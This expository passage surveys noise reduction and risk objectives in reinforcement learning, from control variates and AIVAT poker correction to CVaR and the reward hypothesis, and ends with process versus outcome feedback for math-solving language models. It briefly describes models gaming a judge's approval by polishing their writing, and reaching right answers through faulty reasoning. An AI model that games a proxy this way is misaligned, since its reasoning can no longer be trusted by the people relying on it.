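Subtracting a market index is an example of a control variate, a standard tool for reducing noise in simulations. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula. If $v$ is the result and $w$ is a chance quantity with a known average $\omega$, the corrected result is

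$$\hat v=v-c\,(w-\omega).$$

The best multiplier is $c=\operatorname{Cov}(v,w)/\operatorname{Var}(w)$, and it leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $v$ and $w$. In the example with the shares, the best multiplier is 1 and $\rho^2$ is 0.8, so a fifth of the variance remains.

The multiplier matters when shares don't move one-for-one with the index. If the agent's shares move 1.5% for every 1% move in the index, detecting the same edge takes 1,000 days without a correction, 200 days after subtracting the index's return, and 100 days after subtracting 1.5 times that return.

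If the agent can also hold cash, a designer who subtracts the market's move only on days when the agent owns a share is making a correction that depends on the action. The designer must then subtract only the move minus its expected value, because subtracting the whole move removes any credit for being in the market when it was likely to rise. If nobody knows the expected move, it is always safe to subtract the same amount whether the agent holds a share or cash. Half the market's move is a sensible amount for an agent that is invested half the time, although this leaves half of the market noise in the reward.

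When several agents face the same shock, their results can serve as the benchmark. If ten agents each choose a share on the same day, subtracting the average result of the other nine from each agent's result removes the market's move without anyone measuring it. The remaining noise is 0.53%, slightly more than 0.5% because the average of the other nine shares is also noisy. At that noise level, an edge of 0.1% over the others shows after about 111 days.

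Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, removes luck in the same way when all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, as when they are all probability forecasts of one event. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards can bring back a bias. The mean works less well when each answer leads to a separate episode. If 16 copies of an agent start from the same state but meet different customers or prices, their average accounts for the difficulty of the starting state but not for the luck each copy had later.

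### Replaying the same chance events

In a simulator, the designer can give every copy the same later luck by reusing the random numbers. The variance of the difference between two results is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y),$$

and shared luck raises the covariance. Comparing two shares whose expected returns differ by 0.1% takes about 1,000 pairs of simulated days if each share gets its own market, but only 200 pairs if both get the same one.

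The simulator should draw each kind of chance event from its own stream of random numbers. With a single stream, an action that uses one extra random number shifts all the later ones, so the two runs being compared no longer share the same luck. The designer also needs many different random sequences so that the agent can't memorise them.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses repeated sequences to learn a baseline. In one task, the agent sends each incoming computing job to one of two servers and loses reward for every moment a job spends in the system. The best policy is to choose the server with the shorter queue. But if several large jobs happen to arrive after a good choice, the queues grow and the choice looks bad. An ordinary baseline cannot correct for this because it depends only on the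 current queues.

Their baseline depends on the current state and on all the jobs that arrive afterwards. The proof above still applies, because the agent's choice of server does not affect which jobs arrive. In the two-server task, the variance of the policy gradient was 50 times lower with this baseline than with the ordinary one, and the reward in testing was 33% higher. Only the agent trained with this baseline came close to the best policy.

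Learning such a baseline is difficult because it depends on a long sequence. Mao and colleagues first tried a network designed for sequences, but it brought no significant improvement. They then ran several episodes with the same sequence of jobs, used half of them to adapt a general value network to that sequence, and used the adapted network as the baseline for the other half. They also swapped the halves, so that no episode helped set its own baseline. They tested the method on simulated robots facing random wind, floating tiles or a moving target. On sequences the agents had not seen, it improved the reward by between 25% and a factor of three.

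The method requires the chance events to be recorded, and the paper's approach to learning the baseline also requires replaying them. Above all, the agent must not influence them. Recorded prices meet this condition for a small trader, but not for one whose orders move the market, because later prices then partly result from its own actions.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) assumes more. It covers problems, such as managing resources, in which the designer knows exactly how the system responds to each action and only the distribution of outside events is unknown. A shop that has recorded its daily demand can then calculate what every possible order would have earned.

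The shop has to average these results over many days before it picks the best order. Suppose an item costs 6, sells for 10 and is worthless the next day, and customers are equally likely to want 100 items or none. Ordering 100 earns 400 on a good day and loses 600 on a bad one, an average of −100, so the shop should order nothing. But choosing the best order for each day in hindsight gives an average profit of 200, which no real policy can achieve.

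### Removing the part of the reward nobody controls

Sometimes the reward splits neatly into two parts. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards of the form

$$r=r_{\text{exo}}(x)+r_{\text{end}}(e,x,a),$$

where $x$ is the part of the state that the agent cannot influence and $e$ is the rest. For a commuter, $x$ might be the city's traffic and $e$ the car's position. The total of the exogenous rewards has the same expected value under every policy. A policy that is best for the remaining reward is therefore also best for the full reward.

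Unlike Mao and colleagues' baseline, the split uses only the current state and does not need repeated episodes. But it removes only the luck that adds to the reward directly. A burst of jobs that fills a queue lowers the agent's reward through $e$, and the split does not remove that loss.

Dietterich and colleagues also developed a way to find exogenous variables in recorded data. Their program searches for combinations of state variables whose future does not depend on the agent's actions or on the rest of the state. It then predicts the reward from those combinations, subtracts the prediction, and trains the agent on the remainder. If the variables really are exogenous, a poor prediction only leaves more noise in the reward. But if customers leave a mobile network because the agent has configured it badly, wrongly treating the number of customers as exogenous hides part of the damage.

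The researchers tested the method on a simulated mobile network, built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent chose when phones should switch to another frequency band and was penalized when users had low bandwidth. With the exogenous part of the reward removed, it finished learning in 165 steps. An agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the improvement by then and needed 90 more steps for the rest.

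Removing the exogenous part can also increase the noise. If the agent tends to earn more when outside conditions are bad, the two parts partly cancel, and the full reward is steadier than the remainder. Dietterich and colleagues show that removal reduces the variance of the return only if

$$\operatorname{Var}(B_{\text{exo}})>-2\operatorname{Cov}(B_{\text{exo}},B_{\text{end}}),$$

where $B_{\text{exo}}$ and $B_{\text{end}}$ are the returns from the two parts. They built a task that breaks this condition, with 0.235 on the left and 0.388 on the right. As predicted, an agent trained on the true remainder learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. The control-variate formula suggests subtracting only about 17% of the exogenous return in this task, although that would remove hardly any noise.

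### Learning what counts as luck

Often nobody has recorded the chance events separately. In 2021, Thomas Mesnard and colleagues proposed learning a summary of what happened after the decision and using it in the baseline. They trained the summary to help predict the return but to contain no information about the agent's action. Without that restriction, the baseline could also remove the action's effect, as in the drug example. For a trading agent, the rest of the day's news would be a suitable summary, but the agent's final holdings would not, because they reveal what it bought.

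Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, who cite this work as a way to reduce variance, define luck by an exact formula. They imagine that chance is a second player, called nature, which chooses the next state after each of the agent's actions. The return $G$ then splits into

$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t\big[A(s_t,a_t)+\gamma B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big].$$

$V(s_0)$ is the policy's average return from the starting state. $A$ is the advantage of the agent's action, which Pan and Schölkopf call skill. $B$ is luck, the value of the state that followed minus the expected value of the next state:

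$$B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

For example, the earlier bets A and B are worth +20 and −40 on average, so an agent that picks each half the time earns −10 on average. Without discounting, a loss on A and a win on B split as follows.

| Result | Profit | Average | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A loses | −100 | −10 | +30 | −120 |
| Bet B wins | +500 | −10 | −30 | +540 |

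An agent that learned from the skill column would choose bet A more often, even after this unlucky pair of results.

Pan and Schölkopf learn the split from recorded episodes by fitting all three terms so that they add up to the observed return. They require skill to average zero over the policy's actions and luck to average zero over the possible next states. Averaging luck requires the probabilities of those states, so the method also trains a model of the environment. In tests on five simplified Atari games, the luck term made no difference in games without randomness, as the formula implies. In games with randomness, agents trained with both the skill and luck terms did best, followed by agents trained with only the skill term, then agents trained with neither.

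The corrected result depends on the model of the environment. Suppose bet A, which wins or loses 100, has a 60% chance of winning, but the model puts the chance at 40%. The bet's expected value under the model is then −20 instead of +20. A win is treated as 120 of good luck and a loss as 80 of bad luck, so the corrected result is −20 every time. The correction removes all the noise but makes a good bet look bad.

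Even a correct split gives little information about individual cases. Rawat notes that working out what would have happened to a particular person under a different action requires a fully specified causal model. The luck term compares a result with the average over possible next states, so it cannot show whether a particular patient would have survived on another treatment.

### Correcting poker results for the cards

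Luck makes it hard to tell who plays poker better, even though the probabilities of the cards are known exactly. In 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, describe a method that corrects each hand for luck. It uses a value function $u$, which estimates how much each situation is worth to the player. For a card $o$, the correction is

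$$\sum_{o'}P(o')\,u(o')-u(o),$$

the average value over all the cards that could have come, minus the value of the card that did. Suppose a player is equally likely to get a strong card, with an estimated value of 6 chips, or a weak one, with an estimated value of −4. The average is 1, so the correction is −5 for the strong card and +5 for the weak one. If the player wins 8 chips with the strong card and loses 3 with the weak one, the corrected results are 3 and 2.

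If the probabilities are right, the corrections average zero whatever values $u$ gives. Swapping the two values, for example, would make the corrected results 13 and −8, which are noisier than the original results but still average 2.5 chips. A poor value function therefore makes the correction less useful but doesn't bias it, while wrong probabilities would.

The older method MIVAT corrects only for the cards. AIVAT makes two further corrections for a player whose strategy is known. Good poker players choose some of their actions at random, and AIVAT corrects for those choices as it does for cards. It also averages over the other private cards the player could have held while acting the same way. Burch and colleagues measured the effect on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself.

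| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT, averaged over possible private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68% even though its value function came from a heavily simplified version of the game. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker for which the researchers could calculate nearly perfect values, the reduction was 99.8%. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the values fitted less well, and the reduction was 48% to 75%, depending on whose strategies the method used.

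A designer training an agent on corrected results should keep the corrections for cards but leave out those for the agent's own choices. When the agent happens to choose a better action than usual, AIVAT treats the estimated gain as luck and subtracts it. This helps measure how good a fixed strategy is, but an agent needs that difference between actions in order to learn.

### Fitting the correction to the results

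The guarantee that a poor value function is harmless holds only if someone chooses the function before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed how badly it can fail otherwise, using 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played against professionals. They gave every situation in those hands its own adjustable value. By tuning the values, they could "prove" both that each of the 14 players had won and that each had lost, with less than a one in $10^{60}$ probability that the result was due to chance.

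A designer could make this mistake by accident. When Kim and Sandholm tuned the values only to reduce noise in the results, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. (The big blind is a compulsory bet, and poker players consider winning a tenth of one per hand immense.) They could not all have won, because they were playing for each other's money. A training program that repeatedly adjusts its baseline to the episodes it is about to score risks the same error, so Mao and colleagues used separate episodes for adjusting the baseline and for scoring.

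The original evaluation of Pluribus did not have this fault. Before correction, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, it won 48, with a standard error of 25. Because correcting for luck can reverse the apparent result, anyone reading a corrected figure should check where the value function came from.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain. They report that this lowers the standard error from 99 to 75 compared with their unweighted correction, which reduces the number of hands needed by 43%. But the unweighted correction was noisier than counting chips, and the weighted version needs only about 27% fewer hands than counting chips. The weights can also add bias if they are related to the results, although Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias here at about 3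 thousandths of a big blind.

### Luck that the owner has to bear

Removing luck does not fix a wrong reward. An agent rewarded for profit before transaction costs still learns to trade too much, and it learns this in fewer days.

The owner also cares about some kinds of luck. Suppose one portfolio earns 0.10% a day and moves with the market, while another earns 0.11% and moves three times as much. After the designer removes the market's effect from each portfolio's returns, the second looks better and no riskier. But if the market fell 20%, the second portfolio would lose about 60% of its value. The owner may want to avoid that loss even though the market caused it.

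The designer should therefore first calculate the reward from the full outcome, including any penalty for large losses, and then subtract a baseline that does not depend on the action. For an owner who cares about log wealth, the reward is the logarithm of wealth with the market's move included, minus a function of that move that is the same for both portfolios. The baseline removes some of the noise, and the second portfolio still gets a lower reward whenever it loses more in a large fall. Subtracting the market's move before taking the logarithm would train the agent as if the owner could never lose money in a crash.

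## Putting risk into the objective

An owner who dislikes large losses may want an agent to give up some average profit to avoid them. This preference changes which policy is best, so the designer has to build it into the objective. Reducing noise in learning is a separate aim, which helps the agent find the policy with the highest expected return sooner. A firm that makes thousands of small independent bets needs noise reduction but hardly any risk aversion. Risk aversion matters much more to someone who stakes their savings on a single bet, and if they already know the odds, they have little need for noise reduction.

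### Four ways to score risk

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure gain of 0.3 and a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 10 otherwise. The bet gains 0.45 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Four common objectives, defined here in terms of the return $G$, can reverse that choice.

- Expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$, where $U$ is a curve that flattens as the return grows, such as the logarithm of the owner's wealth.
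- Mean minus variance is $\mathbb{E}[G]-c\operatorname{Var}(G)$, where $c$ sets the size of the penalty.
- Exponential utility is expected utility with $U(G)=-e^{-\lambda G}$. A larger $\lambda$ means more caution.
- CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases.

In the table, the utility rows give the sure gain that the agent would value as highly as the option.

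| Objective | Sure gain | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Log utility, owner has 20 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Log utility, owner has 100 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Mean minus 0.1 times variance | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Exponential utility, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.30 | −10 |

The settings matter as much as the formula. The bet becomes the better choice again if $c$ is below 0.026, $\lambda$ is below 0.045, or the CVaR level is above 79%. Log utility takes the owner's wealth into account, while exponential utility with a fixed $\lambda$ makes the bet the worse choice for both a pensioner and a bank.

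Like the Sharpe ratio, a variance penalty counts lucky gains as risk. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so with $c=0.1$ it scores −80 and the agent would refuse it. CVaR never penalizes gains, but it ignores everything outside the worst cases. At the 5% level, raising the bet's prize from 1 to 1,000 leaves its score at −10.

Some designers use the quantile itself, called value at risk (VaR), instead of the average below it. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) warns that VaR doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. For example, the 10% quantile of the bet is +1, and it would stay +1 if the possible loss grew from 10 to 10,000.

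### Risk over a whole episode

In a task with many steps, penalizing the variance of each step's reward is different from penalizing the variance of the total. Suppose an agent gains or loses 1 with equal probability on each of two days. The total has a variance of 0 if the second result always cancels the first, 2 if the two are independent, and 4 if the second always repeats the first. The daily variances add up to 2 in every case, so a daily penalty is the same whether the second day hedges the first day's bet or doubles it.

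Penalizing variation between the steps of a single episode is different from penalizing variation in the total reward across episodes. Tang and colleagues show how to calculate the variation between steps one reward at a time. If an agent always earns nothing for nine steps and 10 on the tenth, its total never varies, but the variance between its steps is 9.

Sometimes the owner cares about the worst moment of an episode. Nägele and colleagues penalised a simulated moon lander for its top speed. They added the highest speed so far to the agent's state and penalised the agent only when it exceeded that speed. This consistently gave a better trade-off between speed and landing score than penalising the squared speed at every step.

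Penalising the variance of the total reward can make an agent give up rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the chances are equal, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the objective subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy scores higher, so an agent that has received 1 then chooses 0. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that after unexpectedly large early gains, such an agent may even seek losses to keep the variance small. A fund manager judged on the mean and variance of a year's results would have the same incentive after large gains early in the year.

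Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In their proof, an agent's episode ends immediately with a total of 0 half the time. Otherwise the agent goes through a list of numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, and chooses whether to gain or lose each one. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, as in 3 + 5 − 8, so finding a policy with zero variance requires splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem when the list is long and the numbers are large.

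The difficulty comes from the number of possible running totals. Thirty choices between different amounts can produce up to about a billion totals, whereas thirty choices between 0 and 1 produce only 31. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore give algorithms that are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers and the agent can see its total so far. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the general problem with a fixed number of steps as lacking an efficient solution. For endless tasks without discounting, *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a method that finds the best policy in a finite number of iterations.

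### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Another problem with CVaR is that, in a sequence of decisions, the plan that is best at the start can look wrong later. Suppose a trader gains 20 in the morning with probability 0.95 and loses 20 otherwise. In the afternoon, the trader chooses between the sure gain of 0.3 and the bet. The owner wants the highest 5% CVaR for the whole day.

The worst 5% of days are exactly those with a bad morning, whatever happens in the afternoon. The day's CVaR is therefore the average total after a bad morning, which is −19.55 with the bet and −19.70 with the sure gain, so the best plan is to bet after a bad morning. But if the trader recalculates CVaR at noon, after losing 20, the worst 5% of afternoons with the bet lose 10, and the sure gain looks better. This reversal is called time inconsistency. Following the noon calculation makes the day's CVaR worse by 0.15,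 although it would be right for an owner who wants protection against the worst 5% of outcomes from every point onwards.

The repair uses another way of writing CVaR:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_y\Big\{y-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y-G,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed target $y$, the best policy minimizes the expected shortfall below $y$. Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the agent's state includes the rewards collected so far. The designer then searches for the best $y$. In the example, $y=0$ is a suitable target. After a bad morning, the expected shortfall is 19.55 with the bet and 19.70 with the sure gain, so an agent whose state includes the loss of 20 takes the bet, as originally planned. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published this approach in 2011.

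The same idea works for variance, because

$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}[G]-c\operatorname{Var}(G)\big\}=\max_y\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[G-c\,(G-y)^2\big].$$

Ordinary utility functions don't require a search over $y$, but the agent still has to know its running total. In *Reinforcement Learning for Speculative Trading under Exploratory Framework* (Zhao, Tse and Zheng, 2026), the agent maximises the utility of the profit from buying and later selling an asset. Its state includes the purchase price, because the current price alone does not determine whether a sale makes a profit. In a test on simulated price gaps between two shares, their learning algorithm closely matched a conventional numerical solution.

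Exponential utility is an exception. Since $e^{-\lambda(a+b)}=e^{-\lambda a}e^{-\lambda b}$, past rewards multiply the score of every option by the same factor and do not affect the choice. Without discounting, the agent can use

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{-\tfrac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda(r+V(s'))}\big]\Big\}.$$

This formula is the one that favoured lottery tickets, but with the signs reversed, so the worst possibilities dominate instead of the best. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the effective $\lambda$ shrinks to $\lambda\gamma^t$ after $t$ steps, so the agent also has to keep track of time.

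Other shortcuts for CVaR are less reliable. A popular method from 2015 tracks a changing risk level instead of the running total. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which this method predicts a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and shows that the loss from such mistakes has no upper limit. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a case where the best plans for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% each take a different action in the same state at the same tracked risk level, so no single policy of this form can be the best for every starting level.

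### Learning from the worst episodes

The most common way to train a policy for CVaR is to run a batch of $N$ episodes and learn only from the worst fraction $\alpha$. If $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $\hat q$ is the batch's $\alpha$-quantile, the update is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

With 400 episodes and a level of 5%, only 20 episodes count. The factor $R_i-\hat q$ is never positive, so the agent learns what to avoid but gets no direct reinforcement for what worked.

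*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's maze, an agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching a target. The short path passes a post that is guarded in 20% of episodes, and the agent loses 32 points on average when it passes the guard. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path has the better 5% CVaR. During training with the standard method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent wandered until time ran out in all of the worst episodes, for a return of −32. The quantile was then also −32, so every factor in the update was zero and learning stopped.

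Larger batches make this problem worse, because they are less likely to contain an unusually small share of failures. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, the chance of escaping within a million updates of 400 episodes each is below one in ten million.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so the agent learns from successes first. The simulator also produces difficult conditions more often than they really occur, and the update reweights the episodes to correct for this. With gradual narrowing alone, the agent learned the short path, and with oversampling alone, it failed to learn from successful episodes. With both, it learned the long path.

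In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. The combined method reduced the penalty in the worst 1% of cases by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR method did worse on that measure than an agent trained to optimize average performance. In another task, where the agent rented servers to handle user requests, the standard CVaR method kept eight running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more when demand jumped. The combined method requires some control over training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but not when the only data is a trading log.

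### Estimating the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the range of possible returns from each state instead of just their average. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return after action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$Z(s,a)\ \overset{d}{=}\ r+\gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. A common method represents this distribution by a list of quantiles. To learn the 10% quantile, it raises the estimate by 0.1 of a small step whenever a result is higher, and lowers it by 0.9 of a step whenever a result is lower. The two movements balance when 10% of results fall below the estimate. CVaR is then the average of the lowest quantiles.

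The list needs enough quantiles to include rare losses. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles, the bet has one at −10 and 19 at +1, which gives the right mean and 5% CVaR. With only five, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, all are +1 and the list leaves out the loss.

Estimating the distribution does not by itself make an agent cautious, because its objective is unchanged if it still chooses the action with the highest mean. If it instead chooses the action with the best CVaR from the current state onwards, it repeats the calculation the trader made at noon.

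Luo and Delage use quantiles to learn more from each batch. If an agent aims for a total of 50 at its 10% quantile and has already collected 20, then without discounting it needs 30 more. The method finds which quantile of the next state equals 30 and continues from that quantile. This calculation uses every episode, so successful ones also affect the policy. Luo and Delage add this update to the usual CVaR update and compare the combination with other methods, including return capping, which rewards an agent for increases in its total only up to a target. They trained each method ten times on each task, with 20 episodes per update.

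| Task and CVaR level | Risky option | Usual CVaR update | Return capping | CVaR with quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10% | Shortcut through a noisy square | Fails to learn | High return, but some runs take the shortcut | Learns the safe path |
| Moon landing, 20% | Landing on the right, where the reward is noisy | Learns slowly | High return, but does not reliably land on the left | Lands almost always on the left |
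| Balancing a pole, 20% | Staying in a noisy region | Avoids the region but learns slowly | High return, but does not reliably avoid the region | High return and avoids the region |

At a level of 10%, the usual update used two episodes per batch, so small batches may have contributed to its failure. The added noise averaged zero in all three tasks, and avoiding it required at most a longer route. The results therefore show which methods reduce risk when doing so sacrifices little average reward, but give little evidence about choices where safety requires a large sacrifice. Luo and Delage also leave open whether the quantile part would always converge on its own.

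Risk formulas can also help an agent whose owner cares only about average success. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) reweights predicted returns so that agents trained on recorded data rely less on unreliable, highly variable predictions. On a difficult maze, agents that used the ordinary mean reached the goal 38% of the time. Replacing the mean with CVaR raised this to 54% and exponential utility to 44%, while three other ways of reweighting gave between 36% and 40%. The paper's own rule did better than all of these. CVaR's lead over the mean is only about twice its standard error, given five runs per method and a spread of 16 percentage points for CVaR, if that spread is a standard deviation. Every method was judged by its average success rate, so the scores measure how reliably the agents learned and do not show whether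 they took less risk.

### What a single reward can express

A designer might hope to avoid special methods by finding a reward whose expected sum already includes the right attitude to risk. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising such a sum. Bowling and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the latest step, with a discount factor that can vary between steps. They prove that such a reward can express the designer's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms.

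Four of these are the standard axioms of expected utility. The first three require that the designer can compare any two options, that the preferences never form a cycle, and that small changes in probability do not cause sudden jumps in preference. The fourth, independence, requires that if A is better than B, then a mixture of A and C is better than the same mixture of B and C. A variance penalty breaks this axiom. Winning 100 is better than winning nothing, yet a 10% chance of winning 100 and a 90% chance of winning nothing scores −80, while a sure zero scores 0. CVaR breaks it too. In the trader's day, the sure gain is better than the bet when each is taken alone, but the bet is better once each is mixed with a 95% chance of a good morning.

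The fifth axiom concerns time. Suppose two futures are equally likely and the designer can add the same first step to either. Without discounting, the axiom requires indifference about which future gets it. An owner with log utility would rather add 10 to a future worth 10 than to one worth 100, because the money matters more in the poorer future. Log utility satisfies the other four axioms, so adding the running total to the state fixes the problem.

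Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in their lucky-agent example to the fifth axiom and say that adding state fixes it. Adding state does recover the best policy, because for the right $y$ that policy also maximises an ordinary expectation. But the free-ticket example shows that no utility function, even one based on the full history, can rank all policies the way a variance penalty does.

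Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a stricter result for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If two such rewards put every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no such reward can turn a return into its logarithm, exponential, square root or quadratic utility. The formula for exponential utility above still holds because it changes the learning rule instead of the reward. Skalse and Abate also prove that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, so it generally cannot express "maximise profit while keeping expected losses below a limit".

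The theorem on risk covers even sequences that could never happen in a particular environment. If each state can be reached by only one route, the state reveals the running total, and a suitable reward can exist. Skalse and Abate object that finding this reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would stop working elsewhere. They also require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If only the best policy matters, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 otherwise is enough, but the designer must already know that policy. For small environments that the designer fully understands, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a task and, if so, construct one.

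### When the odds are uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the bet's true loss rate is 5%. If the agent has estimated this figure, it faces uncertainty about the model as well as risk. Suppose it has seen five losses in 100 such bets. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true loss rate could plausibly be 9.4%, and at that rate the bet loses 0.03 on average.

Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best result under the worst plausible model:

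$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[G],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of models the designer considers plausible. If the set includes every loss rate within two standard errors, the agent refuses the bet after 100 observations. With the same observed loss rate, it accepts after about 1,020, when even the highest plausible rate leaves an average gain above 0.3. More data therefore reduces this kind of caution. It doesn't change the bet's 5% CVaR, which remains −10 however well the agent knows the odds.

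The two are mathematically related. CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the worst average that an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, while keeping the total probability at 1. At the 50% level, the opponent can double the bet's loss rate to 10%, which gives an average of −0.1. Optimising CVaR therefore protects against some errors in the estimated odds, but not against a loss to which the model assigns zero probability. Also, the $\alpha$ that suits the owner's risk tolerance may not match the uncertainty in the data.

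*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over luck within each plausible model and applies CVaR only across the models, weighted by how well they fit the data. The resulting caution shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. EPOpt, a 2016 method described in *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), instead trains an agent on many simulated versions of a task and updates it from the worst results. A bad result can come from a difficult version or from bad luck, so the agent learns to be cautious about both.

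Robustness lowers average return whenever the worst-case model is wrong. If the true loss rate is 5%, refusing the bet gives up 0.15 on average each time. This reduction can grow quickly in longer tasks. Suppose an agent faces ten bets with separately estimated odds, and the designer allows for every estimated loss rate being two standard errors too low at once. Each error of that size has a probability of about 2.3%, but the probability of all ten together is below one in $10^{16}$. A policy that guards against this combination may refuse bets that are good under almost every plausible model. The designer can give up less return by limiting the combined error across all ten estimates instead of each one separately, although the worst case is then usually harder to compute.

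## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A designer can also score the reasoning behind a decision, which is available before anyone knows the result. This is attractive when the result depends mostly on chance. Suppose trades based on sound analysis make money 55% of the time and trades based on poor analysis 45% of the time. Someone who sees only results needs about 200 trades of each kind before the gap in success rates is twice its standard error. A judge who reads the analyses, and approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the poor ones, needs about four of each to meet the same standard with approval rates.

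But the judge's approval is another proxy. If the judge approves 90% of analyses that are poor but well written, a model trained on its approval learns to improve its writing rather than its analysis. Adding a judge removes some noise but introduces bias, as does rewarding a forecaster for matching market prices.

### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

The first careful comparison of rewarding reasoning and rewarding results used school mathematics, where luck plays little part. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model either on final answers alone or on full solutions written by people. For each problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a second network that scores solutions. Human raters then checked solutions with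 correct final answers for mistakes.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

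The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, but training on answers left more errors in the reasoning. One solution used the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the right number of face masks. The last column is noisy. For example, its first figure is 7.9% if both raters must agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough.

The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77%. Checking the steps was apparently easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not happen in other fields, because a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer, while bad behaviour elsewhere can improve the measured outcome.

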